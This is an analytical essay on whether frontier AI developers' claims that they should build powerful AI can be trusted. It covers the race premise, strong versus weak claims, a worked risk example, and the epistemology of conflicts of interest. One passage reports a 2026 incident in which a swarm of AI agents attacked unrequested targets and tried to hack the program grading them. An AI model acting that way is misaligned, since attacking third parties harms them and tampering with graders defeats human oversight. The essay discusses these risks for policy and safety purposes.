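# Can an AI developer be trusted when it says the safest course is for it to build powerful AI?

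## What developers claim, and why it is hard to check

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Leaders of several of these companies hold that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, but that the world is safer if their own company is among those that build it. They have a conflict of interest in making this judgement because they earn their money by building AI. Outsiders have to decide how much weight the judgement deserves, but the companies hold much of the evidence.

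The warnings come from the companies' own leaders. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* highlights three of them: AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Amodei rejected "doomerism" in the essay but wrote, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". By June he was comparing frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and asking for mandatory testing. OpenAI's leaders talk in similar terms. In early 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* promised to "operate as if these risks are existential", referring to the risks of artificial general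 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans.

Much of the alarm in 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its developer, the developer gets a better model sooner, and that model does a larger share of the next round. If each round is shorter than the last, the people who test the models and build safeguards have less and less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a drastic speed-up had begun around that summer and warned that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. OpenAI treats the same process as both a hazard and a goal. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three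 main aims, because alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is a hard research problem and will need AI help. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* adds the aim of keeping people involved in the process.

An incident in the summer of 2026 also influenced Amodei. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei called the economic damage minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He told every frontier company, including his own, to act as if the incident had happened there.

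### How the companies justify building it

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the oldest full statement of the company's reasoning. Its central argument is that some safety research can only be done on large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and nobody could study those on small models. Some safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those techniques change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from experiments on large models. Anthropic concludes that somebody has to run an organisation that can afford frontier models and puts safety first. It acknowledges that safety-minded research can itself speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable. It also said that it had trained its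 first Claude model in spring 2022 and did not release it until the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed.

The same essay divides the future into optimistic scenarios, in which existing safety methods are nearly enough, intermediate ones, in which a large effort can succeed, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job would be to prove the danger and warn others. In a 2023 forum discussion of the essay, an Anthropic employee wrote that staff opinion, on average, was spread roughly evenly across the scenarios, and called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic one "absolutely terrifying". A critic in the same thread answered that scaling models up quickly is fine in an optimistic world and very risky in a pessimistic one, so a plan that hedges across all the scenarios does not settle whether to scale.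 That seems right, because staying at the frontier provides information in every scenario, but in a pessimistic one it may be a mistake to build frontier models to get that information.

The 2023 argument requires a company to be near the frontier, but not to lead. A participant in that thread recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not at its head. Amodei's later argument, which he calls the "race to the top", gives more weight to leading. He defended it in October 2026 in a public reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) covered the defence on 21 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, in which Amodei says that the forces driving such a race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the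 frontier".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained the mechanism a month later. He wrote that Anthropic publishes safety techniques, which other companies adopt, and risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He wrote that the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also conceded that although a leading company does more to raise others' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field", as critics had argued since 2023. He still regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wants slower progress, with laws that would set speed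 limits on recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a different argument, that society copes better with a gradual transition than with a sudden one. OpenAI therefore favored releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people, institutions and regulators can learn from each while the stakes are fairly low. It called this "the best way to carefully steward AGI into existence" and judged that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. But it said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefit and harm from releases shifted.

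The argument supports a way of releasing AI that any company could follow, but it gives much less support to the idea that the world needs OpenAI in particular. OpenAI later applied the argument to its own history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company came to call its 2019 decision to withhold the GPT-2 model "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this and said that the staged release of GPT-2 had already been gradual deployment.

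In 2026 OpenAI still held that it should build powerful AI, but it also called for restraint. Altman and Pachocki wanted an international body able to slow frontier development, and argued that the future is safer if many people hold power. In September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported the company's appeals for a slower pace in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how far such systems may surpass people. The post also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026) quotes the post at more length in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

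Other developers started from different premises. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general intelligence and use it to solve other problems, especially in science. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta made AI safer by releasing open weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and alter a model, because many people could then inspect it and no single company would control it. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Musk founded xAI in 2023 on the theory that an AI intent on understanding the universe would want to preserve humanity. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded in 2024, promised to build only one product and to shield the work from commercial pressure.

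These strategies contradict one another, so at most one of them can be the only safe course. OpenAI wants the public to use weaker systems first, while Safe Superintelligence planned not to release them. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 for publishing what Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

People mix up two claims when they argue about whether building powerful AI is a developer's safest course. The strong claim is that the developer's strategy is the only safe option. The weak claim is that the world is safer with this developer at the frontier than without it.

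The strong and weak claims need different evidence. One alternative that is at least as safe, such as a coordinated slowdown that works, would disprove the strong claim. The weak claim is only that a catastrophe is less likely with the developer than without it. To take invented numbers, it would hold if the developer's presence cut the risk from 21 per cent to 20. So the weak claim can be true of a company whose work is still very dangerous, and of several rival companies at once. The comparison is hard to check because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the developer had acted otherwise.

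Amodei states the weak claim clearly. He writes in his November essay that Anthropic, run as he describes, could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" if the company did not exist, and that its record validates the strategy. He does not say that no other course is safe. He proposes that companies and governments agree to slow down together, which he thinks would be safer than the present course. His claim that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first is about a group of countries, and any careful company in a democracy could fit the description. OpenAI comes no closer to the strong claim in its writings. It uses "the best way" in its 2023 essay to rank gradual release above sudden release, and a company that wants power spread widely can hardly also say that everything depends on itself.

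Critics nonetheless attribute the strong claim to developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at these companies published in October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) wrote that each American company believes it must get there before the others, "claiming that they are the only ones who will deploy it morally". He quotes no company saying so at that point, and the sentence overstates what Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly. It may fairly describe what people say in private or what their behaviour implies. Bengio also has a stake, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI by a method he considers safer. In the letter he announces more than $200 million of government money for LawZero and says that it needs people like his readers.

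Anthropic came closest to a strong claim when it commented, after the White House issued an accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark is on Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Taken literally, it means that a company must lead to do any good, and two companies that both believed it would have to race each other. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this and some other items on the list better. In a footnote to his November essay, he contradicts the remark outright, writing that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

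### Sincerity, reliability and truth

Whether Amodei or Altman sincerely believes these claims doesn't settle whether they are true, though disputes over the claims often turn into disputes over character. A sincere speaker can be wrong, and a claim can be true even if the company's leaders care only about the share price. It also matters whether the speaker formed the belief reliably, in a way that would probably have led to a different belief had the facts been different. Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing, makes a belief less reliable but no less sincere. Bengio says he fell into it for years.

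In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects to leaving the decision to the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. No proof of good faith would answer that objection, because it concerns the conditions under which Amodei is judging.

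The companies' founding texts deal with this unevenly. *Core views* includes the caveat that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", but in context this doubt is about the forecast that AI will advance quickly, and the essay never applies it to the decision to build. Andy Matuschak, in notes on the essay, complained that it does not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, although all of them would face strong pressure to accelerate. OpenAI's essay from the same season did discuss incentives, pointing to a cap on investors' returns and a non-profit board with power to override commercial interests. Such arrangements are relevant to reliability, if they hold. Giving up revenue for safety, as Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly done, is mainly evidence of sincerity. Neither shows that the weak claim is true, because showing that would require knowing what the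 rest of the industry would have done.

### Private and public facts

Bengio grants that people inside AI companies have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". That is a reason to defer to them, but only on subjects where they have that advantage.

Unreleased models are the clearest example of what outsiders struggle to check. In 2022 hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have known how capable its first Claude model was. Internal test results are also hard to check. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had the evidence first and decided how to present it.

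Developers' plans, and the reasons for them, are also private. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in Anthropic's next big training run, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Outsiders may eventually confirm the delay, but they have little means of confirming the motive. Amodei acknowledged the general problem in his September essay. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote, in a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

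Outside groups sometimes gain access to a developer and make private information public. In November 2026, an outside group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

Anyone can look into other facts, such as what rivals have released and promised, which laws have a chance of passing, how governments behave towards one another, and who profits from what. Much of the developers' case depends on facts like these. The race premise, for example, assumes that others will build powerful AI anyway, at about the same time, if this developer stops. Anthropic's tests of its own models are little help in predicting what the Chinese government or Google would do if Anthropic stopped. Its staff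 may hear more industry gossip than a politics professor does, but rivals keep their unreleased models and plans secret from Anthropic too. A historian or a China specialist may be a better judge of this subject, and has less at stake in the answer.

The weak claim draws on both kinds of fact, often within a single step. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies become more interested in that practice "almost without fail". Outsiders haven't heard from the recruits as he has, but they can see whether the rivals later adopted the practice. The rivals know best whether they did so because of the recruits, and they have their own reasons not to give Anthropic the credit.

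## The argument step by step

Developers and their defenders have made the case for taking part in essays, interviews and blog posts, but none of them has set it out as a single chain of reasoning. Put together from those pieces, the argument has six premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI anyway, at about the same time, if this developer stops (the race premise).
2. Those others would be less careful.
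3. A company has to be at the frontier to influence how safely the industry builds AI.
4. The developer's participation does not speed up or worsen the race by more than it gains in safety.
5. The developer will keep its standards when the stakes rise.
6. No better option exists, such as coordinating a slowdown or staying out.

The weak claim needs the first five premises, but mild versions of most of them are enough. It compares the world with the developer to the world without it, so others need only be likely to build powerful AI and less careful on average. Being at the frontier must give the developer some influence, but outsiders may have influence too. Premises 2 and 3 can also partly substitute for each other. A company with no influence on its rivals can still help by building the most dangerous system itself, more carefully than they would, and a company that never builds that system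 can help if its rivals copy its safeguards.

The strong claim needs the first five premises at full strength, premise 6, and an unlisted premise that the developer's strategy is actually safe. A strategy can be better than every alternative and still be likely to end in disaster. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a narrative in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep humanity safe. Both claims rely on inevitability, but only the strong claim needs it to be true that nobody else can keep humanity safe.

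### Others will build it anyway

Holden Karnofsky gave one of the fullest defences of the race premise in an interview recorded in July 2025. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes.

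Karnofsky was answering people who see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. On this view, every AI company would like everyone to slow down, but none dares to do it alone. A company that races is then part of the problem it complains about, and ought to act as it wants the others to act.

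Karnofsky accepts this reasoning for something like littering, but denies that it applies to AI. He says too many people in the industry do not want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks. Others may think a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world is worth accepting for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business ever. These people would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to hire. He expects that if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, which he would welcome, but the world would be worse off on balance.

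The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) addresses a subtler version of the prisoner's dilemma argument. On some theories of rational choice, people should follow the policy they would want everyone who reasons as they do to follow, even if they cannot cause the others to follow it. On such a theory, Anthropic might have to stop building powerful AI. Carlsmith replies that this reasoning applies only when the others' choices are correlated with one's own, and that some developers' professed beliefs and intentions suggest they would go ahead whatever Anthropic did.

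Rivals' stated positions have changed since then. The blogger Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agreed within hours. They gave up nothing by agreeing, so this may mean little. But if they were sincere, several leading companies would slow down provided the others did, and the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation better than Karnofsky allowed. The race premise would then depend more on Chinese developers and on companies that have yet to enter.

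In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts questions whether AI developers' incentives form a race at all. She distinguishes between people racing and people being in a situation where going fast is the best selfish move. If chess champions are playing chess but all the prizes are for checkers, they are not really in a chess tournament, however hard they play. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city that holds back might be better off.

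People who are wrong about their interests may race anyway, so Grace's argument does not refute the race premise as a forecast. It does affect how long the race is likely to last. If the incentives really reward speed, rivals will keep going until someone changes the incentives, but if they are mistaken about the prize, evidence of danger could change their minds. Grace points out that people use the race to justify both going fast despite great harm to others and giving up on coordination. Both uses assume that the incentives are those of a race, and the fact that rivals are racing doesn't establish that.

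### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The race premise matters more to some defenders than to others. Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of developing it, and that the only viable justifications rest on the possibility that someone else will develop it instead. Amodei would still have part of a case without the race premise, because he counts the benefits of AI as a reason to build it and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

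Philosophers were arguing about this kind of justification long before AI companies existed. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist whose older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague's two claims are the first two premises of the developers' argument. Williams objected that if we judge only by outcomes, George should obviously take the job, and that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

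Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is more sympathetic to judging by outcomes. Glover did not think that people must always avoid taking part in harm, whatever the consequences of refusing, but he warned that people often say their act makes no difference when it does, because they overlook its side effects or because the harm is spread thinly. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can tell himself he has harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm.

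Several AI developers could reason like the bandits, each saying that its own effect on the pace of the race is too small to matter. The comparison is fair if a developer adds to that pace, but not if another company would otherwise take on all its customers, investors and staff, since the race would then run at the same speed without it. Karnofsky expects rivals to take up the capital and much, but not all, of the talent, because some people work on AI capabilities only for the sake of safety. So on his account developers like Anthropic do add something to the pace.

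The ethical debate also separates the question of how likely a catastrophe is from the question of whether to build the technology. The weak claim is only about the first, so someone who agrees with Williams could accept it and still refuse to build.

### Less careful rivals

The second premise has some support from a critic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, posted on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) lists several points in Anthropic's favour before attacking its plan. One is that Anthropic's models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned" than OpenAI's, which roughly means that they show fewer everyday failures to do what people intend. This judgement carries more weight from an opponent of the strategy than it would from Anthropic.

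Carlsmith approaches the premise by imagining the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and writes, "I feel worse in the no-Anthropic case". He concludes that the company is net positive, but calls this a first-pass view and says he is less sure of it than he would like to be. One weakness he sees in the method is that it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. Some of its safety researchers would probably work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind and might make those companies more careful than they are now. Others might work for governments or non-profits. Today's rivals have been competing with Anthropic for those people and often losing, so their behavior is a poor guide to how rivals would behave if Anthropic didn't exist.

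How much a careful developer helps also depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. In October 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that if they are much harder than that, things look grim for everyone. In the second case, a careful company and a careless one would have similar odds of success. Carlsmith leans towards the more pessimistic view. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and describes the best plan he knows of as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

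Amodei's argument works only if the problem is more tractable than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for premise 2 because a rival's carelessness adds much to the risk only if care would have removed much of it.

### Influence from the frontier

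Karnofsky describes three ways of reducing risk that depend on being a competitive frontier company. The company can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its rivals to adopt. It can make responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, so that rivals have to improve. It can also study powerful models and tell the world what they can do. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one such safety measure, and they make it much harder to trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. A university could invent such a filter, but a company with millions of customers can show that it works in a commercially successful product.

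Carlsmith's longer list includes alignment research on frontier models that everyone can use, public demonstrations of frightening behaviour, advocacy for regulation and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time". CA23 again concedes part of the case. It accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

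Matuschak also asked, in the notes on Anthropic's *Core views*, why other companies would take any notice of its safety work. Amodei's account of recruits is one answer, and Karnofsky's emphasis on measures that demand little of companies is another. But leading by example works best for the measures that companies would find easiest to accept anyway, and less well for a slowdown. A rival may copy a filter that slightly slows its product, but it has much less reason to copy a six-month delay that would let everyone else overtake it.

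Influence also doesn't require being at the frontier. Karnofsky himself believes that outside groups have their own advantages and can have just as much impact. That is enough for the weak claim, which requires only that the frontier be one useful place to work from.

### The cost of speeding up the race

Nobody in this debate says that acting on the fourth premise has no downside. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Karnofsky believes that progress would slow slightly if safety-minded people left, which implies that they speed it up slightly by staying. Carlsmith writes that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities, and gives Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. He judges that Anthropic's good actions outweigh this, but he does not put a number on either.

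How much a developer gains from being ahead depends partly on how it uses its lead. CA23 infers Anthropic's strategy from its behaviour and describes it in three stages. First, the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It then pauses and does alignment research until rivals catch up. Finally, it completes the intelligence explosion (rapid, runaway recursive self-improvement) and gambles on a pivotal act, a single drastic step meant to end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month to use for this research. If a few extra weeks of research were the main benefit of years of racing, that would be a small gain for so much racing.

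The race to the top that Amodei describes is a different argument. If the benefit comes from rivals copying the company's safeguards, a short lead is less of a problem. But the company then has to show that this copying has made the industry safer by more than the extra speed has made it more dangerous. Even a sincere developer could get this comparison wrong, because it can point to each safeguard a rival adopts, while the acceleration is spread across the whole industry.

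### Standards under pressure

The fifth premise is about future decisions, mostly those that would require the greatest sacrifice. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Carlsmith thinks that the company made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine, though that reluctance did not last.

Carlsmith is nonetheless wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it acting well when doing so would significantly hurt its business, let alone cripple it. He thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race unilaterally, if it is to do the right thing, and work only on advocacy or on alignment research that it gives away. Its commercial and institutional momentum makes him less confident than he would like that it would do so. He had these doubts even though he had decided to join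 the company.

The first premise also gives a reason to doubt the fifth. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models grow more capable. When Anthropic dropped the policy's commitment to pause on its own, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". This reasoning applies the race premise to a standard the company had already set. If the premise is a good reason to enter the race, it can also be a reason to relax any safeguard that rivals don't have, and it becomes a stronger reason as competition increases. A developer could avoid this by committing in advance to some limits that it would keep even if every rival broke them, but it would then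 have to accept that the race premise sometimes does not justify carrying on.

The weak claim can be true even if the developer behaves imperfectly, because a developer that keeps half of its standards may still be safer than a company that never had any.

### Better options

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have described options that might be better than an unrestrained race. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the ability to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Karnofsky says he sees no way to get risk really low without an important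 role for government policy. These statements don't fit the strong claim that one company's strategy is enough.

But in November, Amodei rejected a pause. His fear that authoritarian states would build AI first does not apply to the kind of pause Anthropic described in June, so long as China also stops and others can verify that it has. His remaining reasons are that a pause would delay the benefits of AI and that he is confident safe AI is achievable, though many critics do not share that confidence.

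Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a specific alternative in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. The plan depends on China's response, which nobody can promise, but Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is also a forecast about governments.

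Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt, asks whether developers have tried hard enough to make a better option possible. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026), he says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". His objection can be right even if the weak claim is true. On this view, a developer that cites the race as its reason for building must also try to end the race, and can be judged by whether its efforts match what it says about the danger.

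Anthropic is delaying its next big training run by six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving AI capabilities. Lifland's modelling suggests that keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation by about two months. The mathematician Olle Häggström earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85.

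A defender could reply that a single company cannot do much more without losing the position that gives it influence. Carlsmith, whose view lies between those of Soares and Amodei, in effect accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, but he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down alone in the world we have. He wants Anthropic to be ready to join the right efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

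### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. Suppose that without the developer the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. With the developer in the race, there is a 30 per cent chance that it builds the decisive system, meaning the one whose safety settles how things turn out. Its own system would carry a 12 per cent risk. If somebody else builds the decisive system, the risk stays at 20 per cent. The total risk with the developer is then

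0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 20% = 3.6% + 14% = 17.6%.

The developer's presence cuts the risk by 2.4 points, so the weak claim is true. Now change one or two assumptions at a time:

| Assumption | Risk with the developer | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 17.6% | 2.4 points lower |
| The developer's entry adds 3 points to everyone's risk | 20.6% | 0.6 points higher |
| The developer's own risk is really 18% | 19.4% | 0.6 points lower |
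| Its own risk is 18% and its entry adds 1 point to everyone's | 20.4% | 0.4 points higher |
| Its example cuts its rivals' risk from 20% to 18% | 16.2% | 3.8 points lower |

In the second row, premise 4 fails. The developer is still much safer than its rivals, at 15 per cent against their 23, but speeding up the race has made everyone more dangerous, including the developer itself. Its care helps only in the 30 per cent of cases where it builds the decisive system, while the faster race does harm in every case.

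The last row shows why Amodei and Karnofsky emphasise influence so much. Better practice among rivals counts in the other 70 per cent of cases, so modest improvements there matter a lot. If the developer's entry added 3 points to everyone's risk, its example would have to lower its rivals' risk by a little under one point to keep overall risk no higher than if it had stayed out.

A small error in the race premise could also reverse the verdict. The original 20 per cent assumes that somebody else would certainly build the system if the developer did not. If there were instead more than a 12 per cent chance that nobody would build it, and that outcome carried no risk, the risk without the developer would fall below 17.6 per cent and the verdict would reverse. Suppose instead that premise 6 failed because the developer could use its money and standing to pursue an international agreement that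 brought the risk down to 15 per cent. Building at 17.6 per cent would still be better than not existing, so the weak claim would survive, but the strong claim would be false.

The developer knows more than anyone about one of these numbers, the risk from its own system, but it also has the most to gain from a low estimate. No existing method can measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe to within a few points. If the developer's entry adds one point to everyone's risk, its entry makes the world more dangerous once its own risk, before that point is added, is above about 16.7 per cent. A company that estimated its risk at 12 per cent would be making the world more dangerous, while believing it was making it safer, if that estimate were too low by five points.

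## What theory says about an interested party's judgement

A developer gains from a low estimate of its own system's risk, but the estimate may still be right, just as a landlord who wants to let a flat may be right that its roof is sound. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of its source the genetic fallacy.

People who want AI development stopped make this point as firmly as anyone. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers readers who suspect that executives talk about danger to attract investment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the executives' motives are weak evidence of how far to trust the executives, and hardly any evidence about the danger itself. They add that researchers with no corporate incentives, themselves included, were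 warning against the race years before these companies existed.

That is a good answer when the claim is that AI is dangerous, because the machines will behave the same way whatever Sam Altman wants. It is a weaker answer when the claim is that the world is safer if a particular developer builds powerful AI, because part of that claim is a forecast of the developer's own conduct. A company's wish for revenue is a good reason to doubt its promise to give up revenue later, even though it is a poor reason to reject the company's argument about neural networks.

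Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of academics and students at Boston University, suspect motivated reasoning on both sides of the AI debate. They think that AI leaders have "drunk their own Kool-Aid", and that many of the academics and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens have done the same. They accept that this doesn't refute anyone's arguments, and that people with a stake are often experts too. But they describe critics presenting information that is accurate but incomplete, which is subtler than falsehood. Developers can do this too, so an outsider who finds all of a developer's arguments sound still doesn't know what other arguments the developer left out.

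### Evidence about the thinker

Epistemologists can give motives some weight without committing the fallacy. They distinguish evidence about a question from evidence about how well someone is placed to think about it, and they call the second kind higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who is working out whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials and maps strongly support the conclusion that she does, and she reaches it. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, which impairs people's reasoning but leaves them feeling clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, but it seems reckless for her to head out over the Pacific as confidently as before.

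A conflict of interest can impair a person's judgement, usually without their noticing. It lowers the confidence that their conclusion deserves, but doesn't change the facts about AI.

Evidence that someone's judgement may be impaired doesn't lower everyone's confidence equally. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), David Christensen imagines solving a logic puzzle and then learning that someone had laced his coffee with a drug that severely impairs most people's logic. He should now doubt his answer, but a friend who solved the same puzzle sober has no reason to doubt hers, even though she also knows about the coffee. Similarly, an engineer on the ground who can read Aisha's dials need not care about her altitude, but a passenger who has only her word should care a great deal.

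Outsiders can assess the public parts of the developers' case for themselves, such as whether rivals would carry on if Anthropic stopped. A developer's motives matter most on private matters, such as the risk from an unreleased model, because outsiders have little to go on except the developer's word.

Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should change Aisha's mind about the fuel. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that attempts to write such evidence into the rules of rational belief lead to a regress, because any rule that allows for exceptions can itself come into doubt. On her view, Aisha should keep believing what her dials support while also believing that she has probably reasoned badly. Many find that combination absurd. Even if Lasonen-Aarnio is right about the pilot, her view does not help the passenger, who has not seen the dials on which Aisha's confidence would rest.

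In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) argues that someone with reason to doubt their own reasoning has to judge their reliability independently of that reasoning. His example is a hospital doctor who has been awake for 27 hours and has just worked out a dose. It would be irrational for the doctor to conclude that tiredness has not affected him on the grounds that the patient's chart supports that dose, because he would be relying on the reasoning that his tiredness puts in doubt. A developer that knows it has a conflict of interest makes the same mistake if it answers the charge of bias by going through its case for building again, however good the case is.

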